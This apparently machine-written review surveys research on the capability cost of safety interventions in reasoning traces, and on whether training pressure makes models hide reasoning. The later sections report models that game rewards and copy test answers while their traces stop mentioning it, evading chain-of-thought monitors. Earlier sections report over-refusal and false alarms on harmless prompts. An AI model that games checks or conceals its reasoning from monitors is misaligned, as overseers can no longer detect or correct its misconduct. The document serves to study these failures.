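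In SAVeR²'s ablations, removing the safety-assessment reward, which scores the trace directly, changed accuracy by only about four problems on MATH-500 and two on LiveCodeBench, with a gain on one and a loss on the other. But the consistency reward still used the trace, so this doesn't show how much scoring the trace affects accuracy either.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a design close to what this question needs, but its aim was to reduce factual errors rather than improve safety. It compared three ways to apply the reward: to every claim in the trace, to the final answer only, and to a summary of the trace that the model wrote. Scoring the full trace did not improve results on every benchmark, possibly because the grader treated tentative steps as false claims, although the model later corrected them. The researchers scored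 the summary in their later experiments. A safety grader could similarly penalize a model for considering a harmful reading of a request before rejecting it, which would discourage useful analysis.

### Why a grader's approval isn't enough

High scores for traces show that the model has learned to write text that the grader approves of, but not that the text contains all the reasoning that led to the answer. In a check of SAVeR²'s grading, people agreed with GPT-4o on 90% of the trace scores, but they were reading the same text, so their agreement can't reveal reasoning that the model left out.

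The consistency reward has the same limitation because it checks only whether the trace and the answer agree. A trace can agree with an answer without having produced it. It can also omit an important influence, as the traces in the thyroid experiment omitted the patient's sex. Training on the score also makes it less informative, since the model may change only what it writes, as in the toy example. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists pressure from monitors and accidental leaks of the trace into grading among the threats to readable reasoning, and SAVeR², Beacon and SARA include the trace in grading deliberately.

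A misleading trace is probably less worrying for the harmful requests in these experiments than for other tasks, because a separate classifier can check whether the answer contains dangerous instructions. In a long programming task, the final code may not show that the model cheated, and the trace may be the best evidence available. A better test of SAVeR² would check whether a monitor could still detect such misconduct after training, using behaviour that the safety rewards never covered. Sun and colleagues did not include such a test.

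## Experiments that steer or cut reasoning as it is produced

In the training experiments, it is hard to separate the effect of constraining the trace from the effect of changing the model's weights. Interventions during generation avoid this problem because they leave the weights unchanged, so any drop in accuracy comes from what the intervention did to that response. A developer can also use a detector to trigger the intervention, in which case the overall loss of capability depends on how often the method intervenes on harmless prompts and how much each intervention harms the response.

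### Adding a sentence to the trace

The mildest method, from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, adds a fixed sentence to the reasoning trace whenever a trigger appears at the end of the text generated so far. The model then continues as if it had written the sentence itself. The trigger can be the marker that opens the trace, the marker that closes it, or a word like "wait". For safety, the researchers mainly used the opening marker and the sentence "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant."

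They tested this on XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Without the sentence, the distilled DeepSeek models answered nearly all the harmless requests but refused fewer than 20% of the harmful ones. Adding it raised refusals of harmful requests by about 40 percentage points. Compliance with harmless requests fell by less than 2 points for R1-14B and R1-32B, and by more for R1-7B.

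The sentence's placement and the wording of the text both affect how the model responds. With a prompt that also reminded it to be responsible, R1-32B refused about 70% of harmful requests when the sentence came at the start of the trace, but only about 50% when it came later. A longer text that told the model to check the request for danger raised refusals by roughly another 10 points, but also reduced compliance with harmless requests by more than 10 points.

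The effect on ordinary tasks is harder to judge because the researchers used a different sentence for each task. In a test of instruction-following, the sentence restated the user's constraints, and R1-32B's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 77.1%. In mathematics, the sentence was an instruction to solve the problem "without thinking too much". The researchers also tried putting a similar request in the prompt. The table gives accuracy on 500 problems and the average trace length in tokens.

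| Model | No request | Request in the prompt | Sentence in the trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 89.4% (3,281) | 88.8% (2,836) | 88.6% (2,494) | 89.4% (2,043) |
| R1-32B | 90.8% (3,101) | 89.4% (2,718) | 90.0% (2,388) | 89.6% (1,891) |
| QwQ-32B | 90.0% (3,926) | 89.8% (3,454) | 90.6% (3,781) | 91.6% (3,151) |

The models followed the request for brevity only loosely. Asking in the prompt shortened the traces by 12% to 14%, while the two measures together shortened the DeepSeek models' traces by more than a third. The largest fall in accuracy was 1.4 points, or seven problems, which is within the noise. Inserting text alone therefore doesn't seem to disrupt mathematical reasoning. A safety sentence might still disrupt it because, unlike a sentence about brevity, it could lead the model to consider whether a geometry problem is dangerous.

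*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* measures the cost more directly, testing several methods on models that reason about images as well as text. One method, ZS-SafePath, opens every reasoning trace with "Let's think about safety first". With this method, average accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, fell from 63.51% to 60.86%.

### Steering a few early steps

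The same paper proposes SafeThink, which changes the reasoning only when a detector flags it as unsafe. The detector is a separate safety model, Llama-Guard-3, which scores the trace after each proposed step on a scale from −1 to 1. If the score is below a threshold of 0, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely", and samples three candidates for the next step.

The researchers chose this phrase from a list GPT-4 generated. They wanted one that made the next step likely to pass the check but changed the model's other probabilities as little as possible. Phrases that didn't mention safety, such as "Wait, think again", didn't bring the score above the threshold, and neither did sampling up to 20 alternative steps without any phrase. Under attack, these models can produce a safe step after the phrase but almost never do so without it.

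When SafeThink could intervene only in the first few steps, one to three steps were generally enough to make the rest of the response safe. The table gives average results in percent. An attack counts as successful if any of three responses contains harmful content in its trace or answer.

| Method | When it acts | Successful attacks | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 44.01 | 63.51 |
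| SafeThink | When a step fails the check | 5.30 | 63.46 |
| ZS-SafePath | On every prompt | 31.75 | 60.86 |
| ZeroThink (empty trace) | On every prompt | 31.09 | 54.41 |
| LessThink (minimal trace) | On every prompt | 31.78 | 52.98 |

The paper reports that LessThink caused its largest losses on VLAA-Thinker (15%) and Vision-R1 (17.6%). These figures are probably percentage points, because the paper also describes the average losses from ZeroThink and LessThink as 9–11%, which matches the 9.1 and 10.5 points in its table. The relative losses would be 14% and 17%.

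SafeThink's accuracy probably held up because it rarely intervened on MathVista. A question about a bar chart contains little that a safety model would flag. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.3, so that more harmless steps failed the check, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.4% for R1-Onevision and from 64.7% to 60.5% for LlamaV-o1, while safety hardly improved. Inserting the phrase into harmless reasoning can therefore reduce accuracy, and the result at a threshold of 0 depends on the detector rarely flagging harmless steps. Harmless questions about chemistry or computer security would be a much harder test of the detector than MathVista.

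### Steering the activations

The adaptive method that Li and colleagues propose decides whether to act before the model has written anything. For each of their twenty safety principles, they average the model's activations over safe examples and over unsafe ones, which gives $\mu_k^{\text{safe}}$ and $\mu_k^{\text{unsafe}}$ for principle $k$. For a new prompt with activations $h$, they compute

$$g_k = \lVert h - \mu_k^{\text{safe}} \rVert - \lVert h - \mu_k^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert .$$

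This is positive if the prompt lies closer to the unsafe average. The method then changes the activations to

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \sum_{k:\, g_k > 0} v_k ,$$

where $v_k$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from the unsafe average towards the safe one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Suppose there is one principle and two-dimensional activations, with a safe average of $(0, 0)$ and an unsafe average of $(4, 0)$. A prompt with activations at $(3, 1)$ is 3.16 from the safe average and 1.41 from the unsafe one, so $g = 1.75$ and the method acts. With a strength of 2, it moves the activations to $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the safe average. If a prompt's activations started at $(1, 1)$, $g$ would be $-1.75$ and the method would not change them.

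Li and colleagues apply the change once, at the last layer, as the model finishes processing the prompt, so the method can't respond if a trace goes wrong later. The decision uses the first eight tokens of the prompt according to the paper's text, but the last eight according to its algorithm. This matters because the first eight tokens of a request may contain only a polite opening.

The choice of principles seems to matter. In a test on just 20 prompts, Li and colleagues reduced the share of unsafe outputs from R1-1.5B by 45 points when they applied only the relevant directions, but by only 5 points when they applied all twenty to every prompt. Repeating the push over the first eight generated tokens appeared to make R1-7B safer still, but much of the text was repetitive or off-topic. A judge can rate such text as safe because it contains nothing harmful, so a safety score alone can hide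 a collapse in capability.

Li and colleagues measured capability on three benchmarks, none of which involves coding. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after steering.

| Model | BBH | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 53.6 → 38.4 | 74.5 → 75.2 | 37.6 → 35.1 | 55.2 → 49.6 |
| R1-7B | 94.4 → 90.4 | 73.4 → 77.0 | 55.5 → 50.6 | 74.4 → 72.7 |
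| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 88.8 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 57.4 | 29.5 → 21.3 | 63.0 → 54.4 |

These falls also indicate how often the method acts on harmless questions. Li and colleagues generated text greedily, meaning that the model always takes the most probable next token. If they did the same on these benchmarks, the response to a question would change only if a principle was active. The 15.2-point fall on BBH for R1-1.5B would then mean that the method acted on at least 15% of those questions, and the true share could be much higher.

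Some of the loss may come from the test conditions. After steering, MiMo scored below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions, so many of its responses probably contained no usable answer. Li and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens, at least in the safety tests, and a reasoning model can easily exceed that. R1-7B's GSM8K score before steering was also 7.6 points lower than in SafeChain's tests. If steering changed response length, it would have changed how many responses the limit cut off.

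Steering can also make a model's traces a worse guide to whether its answers are unsafe. On 2,000 held-out prompts, it reduced MiMo's unsafe traces from 237 to 54, but its unsafe answers only from 212 to 161. At least 107 of the remaining unsafe answers, or 66%, must have followed a trace that the judges did not rate as unsafe. Before steering, the totals didn't imply any such cases. For R1-1.5B, the minimum number of such cases rose from 36 to 99, while for R1-7B it stayed at 6.

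MiMo's steered traces thus fit the definition of concealed reasoning, although no training had rewarded the model for hiding anything. The steering probably affected the tone of the trace more than the decision to comply. Evaluating steering by the safety of the trace alone would overestimate how well it works.

### Skipping, shortening and extending the trace

Jiang and colleagues, who built the SafeChain training data, also tested three ways to control the length of the trace in DeepSeek models. ZeroThink leaves the trace empty, LessThink keeps it minimal, and MoreThink lengthens it. Whenever the model produces the marker that closes its trace, MoreThink removes the marker and may add a word such as "Wait", until it has done this ten times or the trace has reached 10,000 tokens.

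All three made the models safer, and ZeroThink helped the most. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model without a trace can't reason its way to complying. Their analysis of responses to StrongREJECT's harmful requests fits this explanation. An unsafe answer followed 61% of unsafe traces, compared with 4% of safe ones. This correlation may not be causal, since requests that are hard to refuse may produce both unsafe traces and unsafe answers. MoreThink's success shows that a long trace isn't dangerous in itself. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the extra length gives the model a chance to reconsider.

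ZeroThink and LessThink reduced accuracy on MathVista by an average of 9 and 11 points. These losses are much smaller than the 52 to 60 points that He and colleagues measured on MATH-500 when they replaced finished traces with filler. MathVista may need less reasoning, and ZeroThink doesn't prevent a model from working through the problem in its answer. Doing so would preserve some accuracy but move the reasoning into text that users see.

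Skipping the trace with ZeroThink cut Vision-R1's time per response from 6.74 seconds to 3.23, and LLaVA-CoT's from 8.68 to 2.81. But nearly a third of the attacks on these image models still succeeded, and there is no trace left to monitor. Developers who need a model to solve difficult problems would lose a lot of capability with ZeroThink or LessThink for a modest gain in safety.

### Scoring, rewriting and stopping individual steps

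A more selective way to cut is to remove only the steps that look unsafe. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SFCoT*, give each step $t_i$ a safety score between 0 and 1:

$$S(t_i) = 0.3\,S_{\text{lexical}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{semantic}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{policy}} .$$

The lexical score comes from a list of sensitive words and patterns, the semantic score from a small model that interprets the step, and the policy score from a check of how the step fits into the rest of the trace. If a chemistry step scores 0.9 on all three, its total is 0.9. If a listed word then reduces the lexical score to zero, the total falls to 0.63, even though the step's meaning hasn't changed.

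SFCoT keeps a step with a high score in the trace and stops the reasoning if the score is below the safety threshold. For scores in between, it paraphrases the step several ways and scores each version. If those scores vary widely, it rewrites the step, on the theory that a safe statement should remain safe in different words. If repeated rewriting fails, SFCoT gives the user a warning or another fallback response.

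On 195 jailbreak prompts, SFCoT reduced the number of successful attacks on Qwen3-8B from 115 to 24, while a classifier that checked only the final output reduced it to 88. SFCoT rewrites ambiguous reasoning steps. Stopping at those steps instead left 27 successful attacks and lowered the average response quality, as rated by a judge model, from 4.6 to 2.1 out of 5.

On harmless tasks, accuracy fell from 76.89% to 69.84% on MMLU, from 89.84% to 82.67% on GSM8K, and from 69.80% to 63.28% on the MBPP coding tasks. The average loss is 6.9 points, about the same as s1.1-32B lost after fine-tuning on SafeChain, though that loss was measured on different benchmarks. Pan and colleagues nevertheless report no significant decline, because the model keeps 91.2% of its average score.

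Pan and colleagues suggest that part of the loss comes from benchmark questions that carry some safety risk. That is plausible for MMLU, which covers medicine and law, but less so for the school arithmetic in GSM8K. SFCoT lost 9.2% of the correct answers on MMLU, 8.0% on GSM8K and 9.3% on MBPP. These losses are similar even though the material is very different, which suggests a fairly constant rate of false alarms. If every false alarm made the answer wrong, SFCoT would be interrupting roughly one harmless response in eleven.

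### Which edits a model recovers from

A false alarm matters less if the model can carry on after it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this by editing traces that had led to correct answers. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. For each problem, they made seven kinds of edit at five points in the trace, removed everything after the edit, and let the model continue eight times.

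Most of the eight continuations usually still reached the correct answer. Larger models recovered better than smaller ones, and edits near the beginning did more damage than later ones. Several wrong steps in a row were harder to overcome than one. On the logic problems, increasing the number of planted errors from one to five lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy from 99.8% to 99.1%, R1-7B's from 94.2% to 84.9%, and R1-1.5B's from 63.4% to 45.6%.

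Recovery often took many extra tokens. The table shows the percentage change in trace length, excluding the inserted text.

| Edit | R1-1.5B | R1-7B | R1-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +14 | 0 | +1 | +8 |
| Wrong step | +32 | +9 | +10 | +16 |
| False mathematical fact | +66 | +15 | +15 | +18 |
| Random characters | +111 | +34 | +6 | +6 |
| Opening of an unrelated trace | +146 | +21 | +22 | +35 |
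| Unrelated Wikipedia text | +665 | +124 | +54 | +167 |
| Paraphrase of the trace so far | −37 | −60 | −62 | −44 |

One outlier, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, makes averages over all the tested models less useful. Its traces became more than four times as long after every kind of edit, even when the edit added a correct step.

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, even though a judge model rated 93% of the mathematics paraphrases as having the same content as the original. von Recum and colleagues attribute this to a drop in expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences in unedited traces expressed doubt, compared with about 8% in the model's own continuation after a paraphrase, as if the model had adopted the more confident style of the rewritten text. The comparison between edits isn't quite even, though, because paraphrasing replaced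 the whole trace up to the point of the edit, while the other edits changed a single step.

Adding "Wait" after an edit helped models recover. On the logic problems, it increased the share of problems with mostly correct continuations by 20.5 points when the edit was the opening of an unrelated trace, placed early in the reasoning, and by at most 3.2 points for the other edits. SafeThink's phrase also begins with "Wait", which may limit the damage when the phrase interrupts harmless reasoning. SFCoT's rewriting is closer to a paraphrase, so it may remove doubt that the model needs, although it rewrites only one step at a time.

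Models would probably be less robust to a safety intervention triggered by mistake on a harmless prompt than this experiment suggests, for two reasons. First, von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, so the results don't cover problems at the limit of a model's ability. Second, the models could recover from most of the edits by ignoring them, whereas a safety intervention works only if the model doesn't ignore it. An intervention that is more effective on harmful prompts may therefore also be harder to recover from on harmless ones.

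### False alarms over a long trace

Checking every step multiplies the opportunities for error. If a detector wrongly flags each harmless step with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a trace of $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

A detector that wrongly flags $p = 0.1\%$ of harmless steps would interrupt $1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$ of harmless traces that are $n = 200$ steps long.

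| False alarms per step | 3 steps | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 18.2% | 86.6% | Nearly 100% |

To interrupt no more than 1% of harmless 200-step traces, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one harmless step in 20,000. Longer traces require an even lower error rate, and harder problems tend to produce longer traces. Measuring the safety tax on short school problems could therefore greatly underestimate it for difficult mathematics or long programming tasks.

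False alarms are unlikely to be independent. If a harmless question about toxins triggers the detector once, it will probably do so again in later steps. At a rate of 0.1% per step, a 200-step trace has 0.2 false alarms on average. The share of interrupted traces can then be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the alarms fall in the same few traces, to 20%, if no trace has more than one. Clustering would reduce the average loss of capability but concentrate it in subjects such as virology and network security, so a benchmark of competition mathematics would show little of it.

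The damage also depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose a model would normally solve 80% of a set of problems, and false alarms interrupt 18% of its traces at random. If every interruption ruins the answer, accuracy falls by 14.4 points. If the model recovers from 95% of the interruptions, accuracy falls by only 0.7 points. This is a strong reason to insert a sentence into the trace rather than stop it, at least when the detector is imperfect.

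Checking only the first three steps would reduce the share of interrupted traces from 18% to 0.3%. SafeThink's results suggest that early checks catch most jailbreaks, since the harmful purpose is usually present from the start. These checks might not catch a model that first thinks of cheating halfway through a programming task. To catch that, a developer would have to keep checking after the third step and accept more false alarms.

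### The cost of firing and the cost of being installed

The loss of accuracy on harmless prompts can be written as

$$\text{loss} = q \times d ,$$

where $q$ is the share of harmless prompts on which the intervention fires and $d$ is the average number of points lost on those prompts. For ZeroThink, LessThink and a fixed opening sentence, $q$ is 1, so a benchmark measures $d$ directly. For SafeThink, Li and colleagues' method and SFCoT, a benchmark measures only the product. SafeThink's loss of 0.05 points could mean that it almost never fired on MathVista or that firing did little harm. The losses at the higher threshold favour the first explanation.

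A detector also uses computing power even when it never fires. Li and colleagues' method needs only one comparison per principle for each prompt, and they report generation times within a few percent of normal. SafeThink runs a second model after every step. Responses took an average of 7.9 seconds with SafeThink and 7.6 without it across five models, but these timings come from jailbreak prompts, where the method often fires and the response may end in a short refusal.

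Checking long harmless traces could take much more compute. If a trace has 200 steps of 50 tokens each and the safety model rereads the trace so far at each step, it processes about a million tokens to check 10,000. Storing its earlier calculations would avoid most of this work, although the safety model would still have to read the whole trace once.

Separating $q$ from $d$ would also show a developer what to fix. If a model has 80% accuracy, a method that fires on 2.5% of harmless prompts and ruins the answer each time lowers accuracy on those prompts by 2 points, the same loss as from a method that fires on every prompt and makes a correct answer 2 points less likely. The first method needs a better detector, or a response to alarms that lets the model continue, while the second needs a gentler intervention or a way to leave harmless prompts alone.

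## Experiments on whether training pressure conceals reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model for unwanted thoughts can remove them from the trace while the behaviour continues. One way to try to avoid this is to score only the output, as DeepSeek did with its helpfulness reward. OpenAI similarly proposed training only against monitors that can't see the trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* tested this approach on three tasks and found that penalising only the output also changed the trace on all three.

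### How a penalty on the output reaches the trace

Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ reads a prompt $x$, writes a trace $c$ and then writes an output $o$. It earns a task reward $R_{\text{task}}$ for a correct answer, and a negative reward $R_{\text{pen}}$ if the output contains something the developer wants to discourage. Neither reward looks at the trace. Basic reinforcement learning changes the parameters in the direction

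$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{pen}})\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)\big)\Big],$$

so a well-rewarded response makes both its trace and its output more likely. The penalty can affect the trace in two ways.

In parametric feedback spillover, the model generalises from outputs to traces. The model learns from the penalty to write outputs that look safe, and because the same parameters produce the trace, it may start to write safe-looking traces as well. This could happen even if the trace had no influence on the output.

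Conditional feedback spillover depends on the trace's influence on the output. A model chooses each token based on the text so far, so when the trace leaves out an unwanted behaviour, the output tends to leave it out too. That output avoids the penalty, and training then reinforces the trace that preceded it.

Suppose a model passes a test by copying the stored answer, which earns a task reward of 1. The developer subtracts 1 whenever the output mentions the copying. The output mentions it 80% of the time when the trace does, and 20% of the time when the trace doesn't. The average reward is then $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ for traces that mention the copying and $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ for traces that don't. Training favours the less informative traces even though, unlike in the earlier toy example, no monitor has read them.

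### Keeping the penalty away from the trace

The researchers propose a remedy for each mechanism. Reward targeting deals with conditional spillover by removing the product of $R_{\text{pen}}$ and the trace's gradient from the update, which leaves

$$R_{\text{task}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + (R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{pen}})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c).$$

Only the task reward trains the trace, while both rewards train the output. In the example, traces with and without the admission now earn 1 each, so training doesn't favour either. Parametric spillover is still possible because the same parameters produce the trace and the penalised output.

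Mind and face, an idea from the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, removes the shared parameters by having one model (the mind) write the trace and a separate model (the face) write the output. Training the face to write acceptable outputs can't directly change how the mind writes. But the mind can still learn to write traces that help the face avoid the penalty, unless the developer also uses reward targeting. In the team's early experiments with mind and face alone, the method kept a penalised word in the trace only some of the time.

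Using two models takes more computing power than using one because both have to stay in memory and the face must process the existing text before it can continue. With two models of the same size, the early training runs took about 30% longer for the same number of attempts. The researchers estimate that the method would at most double the computation, and a smaller face would reduce the extra computation.

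Reward targeting needs no second model, but it could reduce performance in another way. Since the penalty no longer trains the trace, the model doesn't learn to use its reasoning to plan an acceptable output. That shouldn't matter if the output only has to avoid a particular phrase, but it could if the output has to be tactful or protect someone's privacy, which may require reasoning.

### Three tests of spillover and its remedies

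For each task, the researchers compared training on the task reward alone with training that added an output penalty, with and without the remedies. They repeated each experiment ten times. They measured readability by applying the penalty's check to the trace, but never used the result in training.

Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit the answer by running a checking program in a terminal. The researchers randomised the correct answer, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it from the program. They penalised outputs that mentioned reading the answer, using a simple text match in one version and a judge model in another.

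Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were also random. A hint in the prompt gave the answer, and a judge model penalised outputs that mentioned the hint. On the remaining task, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalised for writing the derivative in expanded form.

| Task | Output penalty, no remedy | Output penalty, both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle in a terminal | Answers almost always correct; monitor detects the copying less often | Training reward stays high; detection recovers fully |
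| Question with a hint | Model still uses the hint but mentions it much less in the trace | Detection close to the level without a penalty; training reward close to zero |
| Factoring a derivative | Expanded derivative disappears from the trace | Same training reward; expanded derivative returns in most cases |

The training reward in the table is the sum of the task reward and the penalty. In the terminal task, the remedies restored the monitor's view of the trace with little or no loss of reward. In the hint task, each remedy on its own also kept the hint visible in the trace, but with a much larger loss of reward. The paper's abstract describes the remedies as a Pareto improvement over regular training, meaning that they improve readability or performance without making the other worse, and this holds for two of the three tasks.

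A training reward near zero on the hint task could mean that the model no longer gave the right answer. If the penalty was as large as the task reward, it could also mean that the model answered correctly but kept mentioning the hint in its output. Only the first case would be a loss of capability. Because the combined reward would be near zero in both cases, studies of this trade-off should report the task reward and the penalty separately.

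The polynomial task differs from the others because a model can solve it without the step that the penalty discourages. Take a simpler polynomial than those in the experiment, $f(x) = (x-1)^2(x+2)$. One method is to expand it to $x^3 - 3x + 2$, differentiate to get $3x^2 - 3$, and factor the result. The product rule gives the factors more directly:

$$f'(x) = 2(x-1)(x+2) + (x-1)^2 = 3(x-1)(x+1).$$

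Qwen-14B was shown worked examples that used the product rule, but it didn't follow them before training. If the penalty led it to change method, the expanded derivative disappeared from the trace because the model no longer computed it. The researchers accept that this isn't concealed reasoning. It is still evidence that a penalty on the output can change how a model reasons, which a developer would want when the penalised step is undesirable. In the other two tasks, the model could hardly have succeeded without the unwanted behaviour, so the disappearance of that behaviour from the trace is much more worrying.

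### When an unchanged score is bad news

An earlier version of the terminal experiment gives actual pass rates. Qwen3-4B had to find the largest connected block of ones in a grid and submit its size. The researchers added a random nonzero number to each stored answer, so an honest solution always failed. The model could pass only by reading the answer from the checking program or changing that program.

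Without a penalty, the model passed 93.8% of the time. When a judge model penalised outputs that mentioned reading the program, the average pass rate was 82.6% after 10,000 attempts. The model also mentioned this less often in its traces. In one longer run of 40,000 attempts, the pass rate was 87% and the judge's score for the traces fell to 0.05.

This benchmark rewarded only cheating, so the safety tax given by the usual formula measured a drop in successful cheating, which a developer would want. The penalty's apparent tax was 11.2 points after the shorter training but only about 7 points after the longer training, when the traces revealed very little. If a score of 0.05 means that the judge would flag 5% of traces, at least 82% of attempts passed unflagged. A single run can't establish a trend, but this one suggests that short experiments may underestimate concealment.

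In another version, the researchers penalised one phrase instead of using a judge. The phrase almost disappeared from the traces, and the pass rate didn't change. The model cheated as often as before, but its cheating was harder to detect, at least for a monitor that looks for the phrase. An accuracy table would show only the unchanged pass rate. A monitor that reads for meaning might still have detected the cheating, so the results with a judge are more informative.

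Scores on real benchmarks often include both honest and dishonest successes. Suppose a coding model passes 60% of its tests before safety training, 40% honestly and 20% by exploiting flaws in the tests. The table compares two possible results of the training.

| | Honest passes | Exploits | Total score | Measured safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 20% | 60% | |
| Same behaviour, no longer stated in the trace | 40% | 20% | 60% | 0 points |
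| More honest work, fewer exploits | 48% | 2% | 50% | 10 points |

The formula gives a higher score to the model that learned only to conceal its exploits. The other model solves more problems honestly, but the points it gains this way are fewer than those it loses by exploiting less. This is a minor concern for mathematics benchmarks such as MATH-500, where the model normally has no access to the answers, but a serious one for programming tasks in which the model can edit the tests. On those tasks, a developer should check how the model passed before concluding that a constraint did no harm.

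Higher scores can be ambiguous in the same way. In OpenAI's coding experiment, the penalised model completed more tasks honestly and cheated less than the unpenalised model, so some of the improvement was real, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. OpenAI concluded that the small gain in capability may not be worth losing an effective monitor.

### Flawed rewards without a penalty

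A trace can also stop being informative even when nothing in the reward discourages admissions. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* compares models trained with a reward that matches the instructions to models trained with one that favours something else. Both rewards score only the output. The experiments used three open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, and three tasks.

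On the length task, the instructions set a word limit, but the model received the flawed reward for exceeding it. The judging task asked for preference scores for two responses that people had rated equally, and the flawed reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini. The coding task asked for a correct program, but the model received the flawed reward only if its program passed some tests and failed others.

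A monitor read the prompt, the intended goal and the trace, and decided whether the model was pursuing a different goal. Its score here is the share of traces from models with the flawed reward that it flagged, multiplied by the share of traces from models with the correct reward that it left unflagged. A perfect monitor would score 1, and one that flagged half of all traces at random would score 0.25. The figures are averages over the three models.

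| Task | Reward hacking, correct reward | Reward hacking, flawed reward | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.32 |
| Judging | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Coding | 14% | 62% | 0.17 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the responses in which a model hacked its reward. The monitor's low scores came mostly from missed cases rather than false alarms. On the length task, for example, a model could write an output three times the limit while reasoning in its trace about how to stay within it.

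These traces meet the definition of concealed reasoning, but the models may have had little to conceal, since writing too much or favouring one company's responses takes hardly any planning. A model could learn such a habit without learning to hide an intention, and its traces could still discuss the instructions because the prompt contains the instructions and not the reward. Either way, a monitor could not detect the habit from the traces.

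The coding results are less uniform. For gpt-oss-20b, the monitor's score averaged 0.26 across three training runs, with a spread of 0.27, so some runs must have produced much more revealing traces than others. For NVIDIA's Nemotron model, the average was 0.01 with almost no spread. Coding is the task closest to realistic misconduct, but three runs per model are too few to establish what a developer should expect.

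Flawed rewards can add content to a trace as well as cause omissions. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on counselling and creative writing, using a reward from a model of human preferences that scored only the final response. Over 200 training steps, about 60% of counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story came to contain "galactic". Repeated patterns also appeared in the traces.

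None of this hid misconduct, but it is independent evidence that rewards for outputs can shape traces, and it comes from a larger model than those in the spillover experiments. The habits also came with a loss of quality. The counselling model's benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.39 late in training, even as the preference model's score kept rising. When Baldo and colleagues added penalties for the habits as they emerged, the late score was 3.84. Output penalties can therefore improve capability, and avoiding them altogether to keep traces readable would mean losing those gains.

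### How far the results apply

The spillover experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. A small model may treat the trace and the output as one continuous response, so what it learns about one would easily carry over to the other. Parametric spillover could be weaker in a large model that has learned to write the two very differently. Conditional spillover should be harder to avoid, because it requires only that the trace influence the output, as any useful trace must.

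Task design matters at least as much as model size. In the terminal and hint tasks, success practically requires the unwanted behaviour, so if a model keeps succeeding after its trace stops mentioning that behaviour, researchers can easily tell that it is still misbehaving. But this design also means that the model gets little or no reward for doing the task honestly, which is the response a developer hopes for.

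Concealment also occurs when models have an honest option. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reproduced it in open models on the grid task and on basic programming problems that had honest solutions. The training combined a task reward with a reward from a monitor that read the trace, so the paper confirms OpenAI's finding about direct pressure but doesn't test spillover. After the trace monitor had stopped working, simple classifiers that read the models' activations still detected most of the cheating.

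The unwanted behaviours in the spillover tasks, such as copying a number from a file, were also easy enough to do without written reasoning. The researchers say that in their experiments the model mostly concealed its reasoning by omitting steps it didn't need to write. Their results therefore don't contradict the view that misconduct requiring long reasoning is harder to hide. None of the three tasks tests whether output penalties could lead a model to conceal a complicated plan, because only the polynomial task required substantial working, and there the model may have changed its method instead.

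Another limitation is that the penalties were strong and narrowly focused. Each one targeted a single behaviour that came up in nearly every attempt. A company training a general assistant would usually score thousands of different qualities, and most of its prompts would offer no opportunity to cheat, so the pressure on any one kind of admission would be much weaker. The company's training would also last much longer, and the experiments don't show how these differences balance out. Still, the researchers found spillover with the first penalties they tried, and the trace became less revealing whenever the output score improved along with the task reward.

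Concealment may also spread beyond the tasks on which a model learns it. In *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks*, Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models to exploit leaked information while penalising them for revealing it. The models could then do the same on unfamiliar tasks, even when the penalty had applied only to a summary written after the trace. The curves presented are from the clearest of four runs, so the result shows that such transfer can happen but not how often.

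A penalty on admissions in routine coding tasks might also make a large model less open on other subjects. If so, a developer could not protect the reasoning trace simply by keeping output penalties away from the most dangerous subjects. Testing for this would require tasks that the training never used and an independent way to tell whether the model misbehaved.

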